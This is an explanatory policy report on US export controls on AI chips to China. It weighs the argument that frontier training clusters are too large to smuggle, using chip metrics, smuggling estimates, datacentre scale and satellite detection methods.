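# Why the largest AI training clusters are hard to smuggle, and what that means for export controls on AI chips

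## AI chips, training clusters and the American export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, and it denies licences for the strongest ones by default. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. BIS (2023) gave mainly military reasons for them: advanced chips can help design weapons and run high-tech surveillance, and China wants AI models that would help it surpass the armed forces of the United States and its allies. Smugglers have still brought large numbers of the chips into China. How much that matters depends on what the buyers want to do with them, and above all on how many chips have to work together in one place.

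### From chip to cluster

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply large grids of numbers, called matrices, and add up the results very fast. Neural networks, the programs behind current AI models, spend most of their time on this arithmetic. The standard example is the H100, which the American company Nvidia announced in 2022. It has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon, roughly the area of a large postage stamp, and over 500 of its circuits only multiply and add matrices (Nvidia, 2022). Nvidia designs the chip, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes it. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the processor in the same package and supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. HBM is also under export control and is scarce in China.

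H100s usually come in servers, single computers that hold eight of the chips each. According to Nvidia, direct links inside the server let each chip exchange 900 gigabytes of data a second with the others, seven times what an ordinary computer connector carries.

A rack is the cabinet that holds servers. Racks used to do little more than that, but in Nvidia's current generation the whole rack is the product. The Vera Rubin NVL72, which Nvidia lists as in full production, connects 72 Rubin chips so tightly that software can treat them almost as one machine. The server maker GIGABYTE's version is 2.3 metres high, 60 centimetres wide and 1.2 metres deep, according to its specification, *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. It holds 18 trays of processors, nine trays of switches and four 110-kilowatt power shelves.

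A cluster is a set of servers or racks on a shared network that can all work on one job. A frontier training cluster is a cluster used to train one of the most capable models of its time. The shared network is slower than the links inside a rack. A Rubin chip can exchange three terabytes a second with the other chips in its rack and about a seventh of that with the rest of the cluster. Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt site has 40,000 Rubin chips in about 550 racks.

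### Why training ties chips together

A model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. A large training run takes a great many steps. In each one, the chips run different batches of examples through the model and calculate how the parameters should change. They then pool their results and update the parameters, so that they all start the next step from the same version. Because chips that finish early have to wait for the slowest, one poor connection can hold up thousands of them.

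Memory is the other constraint. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes thirteen of them just to hold the model. Training needs several times more memory, because the chips must also store pending changes to the parameters and a record of past changes. Engineers therefore split the model across chips, which exchange intermediate results within every training step. Nvidia designed its links between servers partly for models too large to fit in one server.

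Developers can also train one model across several sites instead of in one cluster, which is called distributed training. The sites still have to exchange updates, but the connections between them are longer and have less bandwidth, so they must either exchange updates less often or wait longer for them. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, is easier to spread across sites because copies of the model can make their attempts separately.

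Running a finished model, known as inference, is even easier to spread across sites. A copy of the model in one building can answer a user's request without contacting copies elsewhere. One Rubin rack has 20.7 terabytes of memory, enough to hold 20 copies of that trillion-parameter model. An operator can start with a few servers and add more in another city as they arrive, so chips that come in small lots are useful for inference almost immediately. Before those chips can be used in a frontier training run, someone has to gather them into a large network or find a way to train across several smaller ones.

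### Two ways to measure computing power

Chip counts are misleading when one generation is several times faster than the last, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing power of one H100 chip. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the AI research group Epoch AI, bases the conversion on dense 8-bit operations per second. "8-bit" is the length of the numbers in the calculation; shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process. "Dense" means that the chip processes every entry of a matrix, including zeros. Recent chips can skip some of the zeros in suitably prepared matrices, a technique called sparsity. This doubles their theoretical speed, but dense figures exclude the gain.

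An H100 performs 1,979 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second and a Rubin chip performs 17,500 trillion, so one Rubin chip is about 8.8 H100e and a rack of 72 is about 637. This conversion is rough. With 16-bit numbers, which are also common in training, a Rubin chip is equivalent to only about four H100s. The unit also ignores memory and the network between chips. A total in H100e is therefore a fair guide to how much hardware has crossed a border, but a weaker guide to what anyone could train with it.

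American regulations use a different unit, total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security defined it in October 2023 as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second. The factor of 2 is there because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately, so that 2 × MacTOPS is simply the speed on the datasheet. Only dense speeds count. If a chip handles numbers of several lengths, the length that gives the highest TPP decides.

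Nvidia lists the H100's speed on 8-bit numbers as 3,958 trillion operations a second with sparsity, which is 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The H100 is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations a second with sparsity and 989.5 trillion without, but multiplying 989.5 by 16 gives the same TPP.

The strictest control covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold, while its predecessor, the A100, barely exceeds it at 4,992. The control also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance density, meaning TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without this second test, a manufacturer could split a powerful design into several small chips, each under 4,800, and customers could connect them. A milder control covers some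 chips that meet neither test.

### How an export control works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS its main powers, and BIS uses them to issue the Export Administration Regulations. A company that wants to ship something abroad has to work out what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

BIS's list of controlled items includes AI chips above the thresholds and the servers that contain them. For each entry, the regulations name the destinations to which exports require a licence. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, is in Country Group D:5, the countries under an American arms embargo. The regulations treat Macau the same way for chips.

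An export may need a licence because of who will use the goods, even when the destination alone would not require one. BIS maintains an Entity List of organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence; the Chinese technology company Huawei has been on it since 2019. For AI chips, the location of the user's headquarters also matters, so a subsidiary of a Chinese company needs a licence wherever it operates. The withdrawal of a later rule left some doubt about this requirement, but BIS guidance confirmed it in May 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Some purposes, such as building a supercomputer in China, also require a licence.

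A licence is the government's permission for a proposed shipment. The exporter applies to BIS, which consults other agencies and decides under a published policy for that kind of case. The policy may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. A licence requirement with a presumption of denial has nearly the same effect as a ban, though it is not formally one.

A German company can buy a server with eight H100s for use in Germany without a licence. If the buyer is the German branch of a Chinese company, the seller needs a licence and should expect a refusal. If the German company later resells the server to a buyer in Shanghai, it needs a licence for that sale, even though no American takes part. The regulations cover exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers from one user to another within a country,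 so they still apply to a chip after its first sale.

Most evasion happens after the sale. Diversion means sending chips bought for a permitted buyer or country on to a forbidden one, and smuggling means physically moving controlled chips into China in breach of the American rules. When making a sale, the exporter relies heavily on what the buyer declares. BIS can later carry out an end-use check to see whether the goods are where the buyer said they would be.

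### Why the rules reach Taiwan, and stop at the Chinese border

TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan, and many finished servers never pass through the United States. American law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which has several versions for different goods. A recurring test in the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations is whether the plant that made an item, or a major component of that plant, is itself the direct product of American technology. Advanced chip factories currently need American machines and software, so their output can fall under American rules wherever the factories are. The version for advanced computing chips applies to destinations worldwide. It remained in place after the latest changes, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

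The export controls deter some of the companies they legally cover more than others. TSMC, Nvidia and the large server makers have a great deal to lose from a violation because they depend on American suppliers and customers. A trading company set up last year in a third country, with a rented office and one large order, has much less to lose.

Epoch AI points out that selling or owning export-controlled chips is not illegal in China, so a dealer in Shenzhen can advertise smuggled H100s and a company can install them in its data centre. The Chinese authorities have no duty to look for the chips or to help American investigators find them. American officials therefore have to enforce the controls mostly before the chips reach China, while the hardware is still with a manufacturer, a distributor or a data centre in a country that cooperates.

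### The main rules since 2022

The controls have changed often, and they have not always moved in the same direction.

- **October 2022:** BIS introduced the first general licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to China.
- **October 2023:** BIS adopted the TPP and performance-density thresholds and extended the licence requirement to more countries and to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.
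- **January 2025:** the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration abandoned that May without ever enforcing it.
- **April 2025:** the Commerce Department required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier limits; it lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip itself.
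- **January 2026:** with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.
- **November 2026:** with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the licence requirement to chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies.

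The last entry concerns remote access, which means using chips over a network while they stay in a datacentre in another country. Before that rule, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it could not import. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* counted computing power from third parties and some advanced chips under licence among the parts of the supply chain still open to China. Chinese developers have therefore always had ways to use American chips other than smuggling.

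## The argument that the largest clusters are too big to smuggle

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at step-by-step reasoning. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, and the export controls looked weak because a Chinese developer had nearly caught up despite them. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), replied that the controls were working. He accepted that smugglers had probably supplied some of DeepSeek's chips. But in his view the important question was whether China could get millions of chips, and he did not believe the controls were designed to keep out a few tens of thousands. Shipments in the millions would be harder to hide because of the money involved. A buyer can hide $1 billion of economic activity, he wrote, but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He added that a million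 chips might also be physically difficult to smuggle.

Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with DeepSeek and stands to gain if its Chinese rivals have fewer chips. His stated reason for supporting export controls is to keep an authoritarian government from gaining military dominance through AI. Several figures in his argument are his own estimates.

### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

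The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, but DeepSeek had not confirmed this. Amodei estimated that the chips cost about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, and guessed that the major American developers had at most two to three times as many. The 50,000 figure covered DeepSeek's whole stock, which it also used for research. The $6 million that made headlines covered only the training of V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1.

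In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, Amodei said that about 10,000 of the 50,000 chips were reportedly H100s, which Nvidia could never legally sell in China. Either someone smuggled them, or a Chinese shell company used them in a country that allowed them. Others were H800s, a version with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. The rest were H20s, which were still legal at the time.

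The DeepSeek example therefore does not show that anyone hid $1 billion of chip purchases. At Amodei's average price, 10,000 H100s cost about $200 million, and DeepSeek had no need to hide its purchases of the other chips. Amodei gave no other evidence for drawing the line somewhere between $1 billion and $10 billion, so it is a rule of thumb. The example is better evidence of what a company can do with 50,000 chips. Amodei judged V3 to be close to American models seven to ten months older.

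### Four premises

Amodei did not set out the argument formally. Its conclusion, that smuggling cannot give China a frontier system, requires something like the following premises.

1. A frontier system needs about a million advanced chips, which cost tens of billions of dollars.
2. Nobody can acquire chips for China on that scale without the American authorities noticing.
3. When the authorities notice, they stop the trade before enough chips have arrived.
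4. China has no other source of the same computing power.

The million chips in premise 1 are a forecast. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that efficiency gains like DeepSeek's would not reduce the number of chips needed, because developers spend what they save on training better models. He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold each year, but spending on the best models keeps rising because more capable models are so valuable.

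That fourfold fall also limits the argument. If the chips for a certain model cost $10 billion this year, and the cost falls at Amodei's rate, they will cost $2.5 billion next year and about $600 million the year after, which by his own reckoning is a small enough purchase to hide. The chips for a $100 billion model would take between three and four years to fall to that price. Size can therefore delay a Chinese developer in reaching a given level of ability, but only temporarily. This is consistent with Amodei's aims. He told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years was not feasible, and that a two-year lead would be long enough to spend part of it making AI systems safe.

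Premises 2 and 3 are separate claims, because the authorities could notice a smuggling trade without stopping it. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Grunewald and Aird (2023) guessed that if smugglers brought in more than 25,000 leading chips a year, there was a 70% chance that BIS would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of that point. BIS would then have to investigate. At the time, it had one export control officer in Singapore, who also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. Investigators can take years to unravel a network of shell companies, while smugglers can set up a new one in days. If the lead is two years, taking one year to respond loses half of it. Even after the smuggling stops, the chips already in China can be used to train one model after another.

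On other sources of computing power (premise 4), Amodei was confident that Chinese-made chips would not catch up during the period he cared about, which he thought would end by 2030. He expected them to take perhaps 10 to 15 years. He was less sure about Chinese customers renting chips from American companies. He told ChinaTalk that rented chips worried him less than chips in China because an American company can cut off a Chinese customer at once, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. He thought the United States would eventually have to stop such renting, at least on a large scale.

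A developer could also combine sources. Suppose it needs a million chips and can rent 400,000, buy 300,000 under licence and smuggle 300,000. Together these are enough, though no single source is, and the smuggled share may be small enough to escape notice. (The developer would still have to train across several sites, since the rented chips are abroad.) Premise 4 therefore has to cover the combined total of everything else China can get.

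If the first three premises hold, a Chinese developer cannot build a frontier system from smuggled chips alone. If the fourth also holds, it cannot build one at all while the controls last and the frontier stays that expensive. Smuggling would still be harmful, because a developer can do a great deal with fewer than a million chips, as DeepSeek did, and can use them to serve customers or run experiments as well as to train. Premise 3 also depends on enforcement, so if officials stopped pursuing smuggling because they thought it did not matter, they would remove one of the reasons for thinking so.

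Amodei still thought enforcement mattered. He wrote that only "well-enforced" controls could keep China from getting millions of chips, and he wanted the United States to ban the H20 as well. A few months later, in comments on the AI Diffusion Rule, Anthropic proposed measures against smuggling. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) names smuggled chips and datacentres abroad among the main reasons why Chinese developers have stayed close to American ones. It also cites distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei credits the controls with much of the American lead and calls for tighter ones.

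### What a smuggler has to hide

"Too big to smuggle" can refer to at least four tasks: getting chips out of the legal supply chain, gathering them in one place, hiding the building that holds them, and hiding who uses the chips. A cluster's size makes some of these tasks much harder than others.

Most writing on chip smuggling is about the supply chain. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides the process into buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port and passing through other countries. It identifies 11 tactics smugglers could use.

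Transport is probably not the hard part of smuggling a large cluster. By Grunewald and Aird's figures, a server with eight H100s weighs 123 kilograms, and an Airbus A380 could lift about 550 of them, or 4,400 chips. Moving a million H100s would take about 230 flights, or fewer than five a week for a year, which is a large operation but one an airline could manage. The load also shrinks with each generation of chips, since about 114,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips match the computing power of a million H100s. Grunewald and Aird thought it harder overall to obtain the chips than to move them, because so few companies make them.

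Others have argued from the size of a single rack, but this argument is much weaker than Amodei's, because a two-ton rack is ordinary freight that smugglers can ship like anyone else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," according to Fortune. He said that a Grace Blackwell system, Nvidia's rack-sized product at the time, weighed nearly two tons and would not fit in a backpack. A few weeks later, David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that eight-foot racks "don't walk out doors" and that inspectors could easily check on them, according to *Trump's AI czar downplays risk AI chip exports could be smuggled* (Alper, 2025). In March 2026, after prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks quoted Huang's remark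 in a letter (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Huang was seeking licences to sell in China when he made the remark, so his commercial interest was opposed to Amodei's.

Smuggled chips go to different buyers, so gathering them in one cluster is a separate problem. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Those chips are useful to the institutions that have them but contribute nothing to a frontier training cluster. Some developers seem to have gathered more. According to a US official cited in a letter from the Office of Senator Cotton, DeepSeek trained its latest model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably clustered in a datacentre in one of China's autonomous regions.

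Size seems to matter most for the building, since a gigawatt-class datacentre is hard to overlook. But owning the chips is legal inside China, so an owner there does not need to hide the datacentre. The official in the Cotton letter apparently knew roughly where DeepSeek's chips were, and DeepSeek still trained the model. Seeing a datacentre go up helps only if it leads officials to the suppliers while deliveries are still under way.

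In other countries, the only thing to hide may be who uses the chips. A datacentre in Malaysia can buy its chips lawfully and appear on every official register even though the company behind it, or its main customer, is Chinese. Grunewald and Aird's definition of smuggling excluded such cases because it required chips to cross the Chinese border. When they wrote, shortly before the October 2023 rules, a company such as Alibaba could still legally fill a datacentre in Indonesia with H100s. A million chips are no harder to move in such a case than in any other datacentre project, because they don't have to enter China.

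### One purchase of $10 billion or a hundred of $100 million

Amodei's figures are totals, and smugglers do not have to buy the total at once. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), mentions a smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s, or $50,000 a chip including the servers. About 83 such orders would total $10 billion and 200,000 chips. A million chips would take more than 400 orders and cost $50 billion.

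Suppose that a buyer splits a $10 billion order into a hundred purchases of $100 million, and that the authorities have an independent 5% chance of discovering each one. The chance that they discover none is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so they will almost certainly notice something, as premise 2 requires. On average, though, they will find only five purchases, and the buyer will still receive chips worth $9.5 billion. If the buyer instead places a single $10 billion order, and the authorities have an 80% chance of discovering and stopping it, the buyer has a 20% chance of receiving all the chips and otherwise receives none. The average is then $2 billion worth of chips.

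These percentages are only illustrative, and real discoveries are not independent, because one seized shipment can lead investigators to a dealer who has supplied dozens of buyers. A hundred purchases also require a hundred sets of false papers and involve many more people who might talk. Even so, when a buyer splits an order, the authorities have to succeed many times instead of once, and quickly enough to keep the total down.

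Bulk orders can sometimes work at least as well for smugglers as small ones. Grunewald and Aird compared two schemes that Chinese buyers might run in 2025 if the United States took no new measures to stop them. In the first, many shell companies placed small orders with distributors. In the second, a few cloud companies with real customers ordered in bulk from Nvidia or the server makers and sent a large part of the chips on to China.

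| Scheme | Central estimate for 2025 | 95% range | Chance of more than 25,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many shell companies, small orders | 1,500 chips | 10 to 190,000 | 13% |
| A few cloud companies, bulk orders | 14,000 chips | 900 to 210,000 | 33% |

The ranges are so wide that the difference between the schemes is uncertain, but the reasoning behind it matters for Amodei's claim. Nvidia takes part in large orders even when the buyer goes through a server maker, and it checks these buyers more strictly than a distributor would. A cloud company with real customers may pass those checks. It only has to hide where the chips go afterwards, so a $10 billion order can appear in Nvidia's accounts and in the newspapers without revealing that the chips are for China.

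### From 25,000 chips to a million

Fifteen months before Amodei's essay, analysts were worrying about far smaller numbers of chips. Grunewald and Aird treated more than 25,000 a year as enough to undo part of the controls' effect. They called the figure somewhat arbitrary, but chose it because OpenAI had, by one estimate, trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, and because that many leading chips a year should keep at least one Chinese laboratory going for about five years. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) was stricter, recommending that smuggling be kept well below what a single laboratory needs, ideally to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

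Amodei's figure of a million chips is 40 times the IAPS benchmark. A million H100s would have more than 120 times the benchmark's computing power, because its 25,000 A100s equal only about 7,900 H100s. Part of the increase reflects the fact that frontier developers now use far more computing power than GPT-4 needed. The rest arises because the 2023 studies estimated how many chips would keep a capable Chinese laboratory operating, while Amodei estimated how many would let China match the United States at the most expensive point in the race. DeepSeek's record supports the older benchmark for its original purpose, since the company came within a year of the American frontier with about 50,000 chips, many of them weakened versions.

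Grunewald and Aird expected smuggling to grow as the world made more chips, so a higher threshold does not automatically put the frontier out of smugglers' reach. That depends on the share of production they would have to divert. The study assumed that Nvidia would make five million leading chips a year from 2025, so 25,000 chips would be 0.5% of a year's output and a million would be 20%. Its upper estimate for smuggling was about 4%, far below the 20% needed for a million chips, which supported Amodei's argument. The gap looks narrower now that Epoch AI's median estimate puts the total smuggled through 2025 at 660,000 H100e.

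## What a gigawatt-class cluster consists of, and how visible it is

Amodei thought a million chips might be hard to smuggle simply because of their bulk. Whether he was right depends on how much hardware a frontier training cluster contains, how much of it has to come from abroad, and whether anyone would notice the building that houses the cluster.

### One gigawatt, worked through

Suppose a developer builds a site whose computers can draw one gigawatt, using Blackwell Ultra chips, the Nvidia generation before Rubin. The server maker HPE sells these chips in a 72-chip rack called the GB300 NVL72. The rack weighs about 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) with its coolant and has a nominal power of 132 kilowatts.

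Equipment outside these racks, such as network switches, draws power too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* allows for it with the formula

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14,

where IT power means the capacity available for computing hardware, excluding cooling. By this formula each rack takes up about 150 kilowatts, so one gigawatt is enough for about 6,650 racks, or 478,000 chips.

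SemiAnalysis puts Rubin's dense 8-bit speed at about 3.5 times that of the GB200, an earlier Blackwell product, which makes a Blackwell chip equal to about 2.5 H100s. Blackwell Ultra is about as fast as the GB200 on 8-bit numbers, so the whole site has the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s.

Together the racks weigh about 10,000 tonnes. Moving them would take about 150 flights by Airbus A380, given the load per flight that Grunewald and Aird assumed. Each rack is 60 centimetres wide and 107 centimetres deep, so side by side with no aisles they would cover only 4,300 square metres, about 60% of a football pitch.

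Most of the rest of the site delivers electricity and removes heat. Nearly all the power the computers use turns into heat, so at full load the cooling system has to remove about a gigawatt. HPE's racks need coolant distribution units, which transfer heat from the liquid in the racks to the building's water circuit. Each unit serves at most eight racks, so the site needs about 830 of them. The water then has to release its heat outdoors. Epoch AI describes a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimates their combined capacity at about 210 megawatts. The gigawatt site would need at least 34 towers of that size. Under Epoch AI's usual assumptions, cooling and other overheads bring the whole site's peak draw to 1.2 to 1.4 gigawatts.

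Epoch AI's cost model gives $38 billion for a gigawatt of IT power. Servers and networking make up $26 billion of that, or about $54,000 a chip, and land, buildings and utility works make up the other $12 billion. This is an average, and actual prices vary a good deal. A year earlier, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put the total at $44 billion. On either figure, the computing hardware alone costs well over twice the $10 billion that Amodei thought a buyer would struggle to hide.

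### The largest sites in November 2026

Sites of this size now exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, first at 1,037 megawatts, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI also publishes a profile of each site, including *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), *Colossus 2* (2026), *Colossus 1* (2026) and *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which covers a Huawei datacentre in Inner Mongolia.

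| Site | IT power | Computing power | Estimated cost | Chips | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | $39.3 billion | Amazon Trainium2 | 790 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 H100e | $35.8 billion | Nvidia B200 and B300 | 1,180 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | $12.9 billion | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 | 810 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e | $6.4 billion | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 480 |

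Colossus 2 most closely matches the worked example, which would give 1.14 million H100e for 946 megawatts. New Carlisle draws more electricity than Colossus 2 but has about a quarter less computing power, because Amazon used a different chip there.

These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, the range is about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The ranking also changes as new buildings open. Another edition of Epoch AI's directory lists Colossus 2 first, at 1,246 megawatts.

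A gigawatt-class datacentre may contain more than one cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings up to about ten kilometres apart as a single site if they have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. Several customers may also share a site. The table therefore shows how much hardware companies can gather in one place, which is an upper limit on what they use for a single training run there.

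According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028.

### Fewer boxes in each generation

A given amount of computing power becomes less bulky with each new generation of chips. According to Nvidia, a Vera Rubin rack weighs roughly 4,000 pounds. That is about a fifth more than HPE's Blackwell Ultra rack, but the Rubin rack has 3.5 times the computing power. The table shows what it takes to assemble one million H100e with chips from each of three generations.

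| | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 396,000 | 113,000 |
| Boxes | 125,000 servers | 5,500 racks | 1,570 racks |
| Weight | 15,400 tonnes | 8,200 tonnes | 2,850 tonnes |
| Power | about 1,500 MW | 830 MW | 280 to 490 MW |
| Cost of the site | $57 billion | $31 billion | $11 billion to $19 billion |

The H100 weight is based on Grunewald and Aird's figure for a server and excludes the cabinets. Rubin has a range because suppliers plan for different loads. Nvidia's reference design fits 40,000 chips into 100 megawatts by giving racks less than their maximum power and shifting power to the racks that need it. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows five megawatts for every 1,152 chips, or about 23,000 chips in 100 megawatts. The costs use Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for all three generations, because Epoch AI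 finds that the price of AI chips per watt has hardly changed.

Weight per H100e falls by more than 80% from the H100 to Rubin, and power by roughly 70 to 80%. Arguments that rely on the bulk of a fixed number of H100e therefore get weaker every couple of years. A million H100e in Rubin racks would need about 42 A380 flights instead of 230, and at the low end of the range the whole site would cost little more than Amodei's $10 billion.

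But the number of H100e needed to match the frontier keeps rising. If the largest site doubles its computing power every seven months, it grows almost elevenfold in two years. Computing power per rack grew about 3.5 times between the GB200, which Nvidia first shipped in 2024, and Rubin, which followed in 2026. Keeping pace with the largest site would therefore take about three times as many racks at the end of those two years as at the start. So bulk remains some obstacle to matching the newest American clusters, but it is a much smaller obstacle to matching those of two years ago.

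Even for a new cluster, a smuggler does not have to carry whole racks, because a rack comes apart into trays. The smuggler can ship the trays separately and buy or build the cabinet at the other end. In the Rubin version, each processor tray holds four Rubin chips, or about 35 H100e. These trays have no internal cables or hoses, which Nvidia says has cut the time to assemble one from nearly two hours to five minutes.

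### What a cluster needs besides chips

Nvidia's standard unit for a large Rubin installation has 40 racks, and only 16 of them hold Rubin chips. The others contain ordinary processors, storage, network switches and a separate type of chip for inference. A buyer interested only in training could leave some of these out, but would still need the network switches.

Copper cables between racks work over distances of up to about three metres. Beyond that, the signal has to travel as light through glass fibre, with a small module called a transceiver at each end to convert it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design for 8,192 chips that uses 256 switches to connect the servers and 36 more to connect those switches to one another. At the same ratio, a site with 478,000 chips would need about 17,000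 switches. This estimate is rough because newer switches have more ports and larger networks need more layers.

The network also accounts for much of the maintenance. Technicians have to unplug and reseat transceivers, clean dust off the fibres and replace failed links by hand. Teague and colleagues quote figures showing that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a training run on all 478,000 chips of the worked example would be interrupted every six or seven minutes. Operators of very large clusters therefore need software that can recover quickly, spare machines and a steady supply of parts.

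A lawful customer can buy much of this as a service. HPE offers a three-year warranty with on-site repair, firmware updates, spare-parts kits for the coolant units and engineers who stay at the customer's site. Supermicro has blueprints for up to one gigawatt and provides a team for everything from the site survey to later support. The owner of smuggled racks would have to do without most of this, because American rules forbid companies to service goods they know were exported illegally.

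Most of the other equipment, including ordinary switches, optical modules, chillers, generators and transformers, can generally go to China without a licence unless the buyer is on the Entity List or the exporter knows it is for a forbidden purpose. The most relevant forbidden purpose is use in a supercomputer, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as a system that can perform at least 200 quadrillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. By Nvidia's figures, 22 Rubin racks would meet that definition. The supercomputer rule extends the licence requirement to many less powerful chips, computers and electronic parts if the exporter knows they are for such a system, but it has little effect on cooling towers or transformers.

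China makes most of this equipment itself. Two Chinese companies, Innolight and Eoptolink, are among the world's largest makers of optical modules. Huawei sells datacentre switches, and China has a large electrical transformer industry. Huawei has also built the Horinger site around its own AI chips, so it could evidently obtain power and cooling for a 170-megawatt datacentre.

A Chinese developer can therefore order most of the $12 billion of construction in the worked example at home, openly and legally. It only has to smuggle the trays with the chips and the switches that join them inside the rack. These are worth far more than $10 billion, but they are much smaller than the datacentre and can arrive in many shipments over months or years.

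### How outsiders find a datacentre

To locate a datacentre, Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news report or an existing database, then searches satellite images for the exact site. After press reports that Amazon had datacentres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

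From above, a large datacentre can look like a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* suggests looking at the edges of the building. A building with only trucks and loading bays there is probably a warehouse. An AI datacentre usually has cooling equipment beside it or on the roof, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. A resolution of 50 centimetres is enough to identify these features, and commercial suppliers sell images for about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre.

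The cooling equipment also indicates how much power the computers can draw. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which estimates the capacity of a unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans. The researchers count the units and calculate

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. When they had another figure to compare with, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Mistakes about the type of equipment matter more. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers at first took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and arrived at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

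Paper records help catch such errors. In the United States, datacentres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application may include the number of generators, the owner and the building plans. For Abilene, Epoch AI compared six sources, whose figures for the power of each building ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

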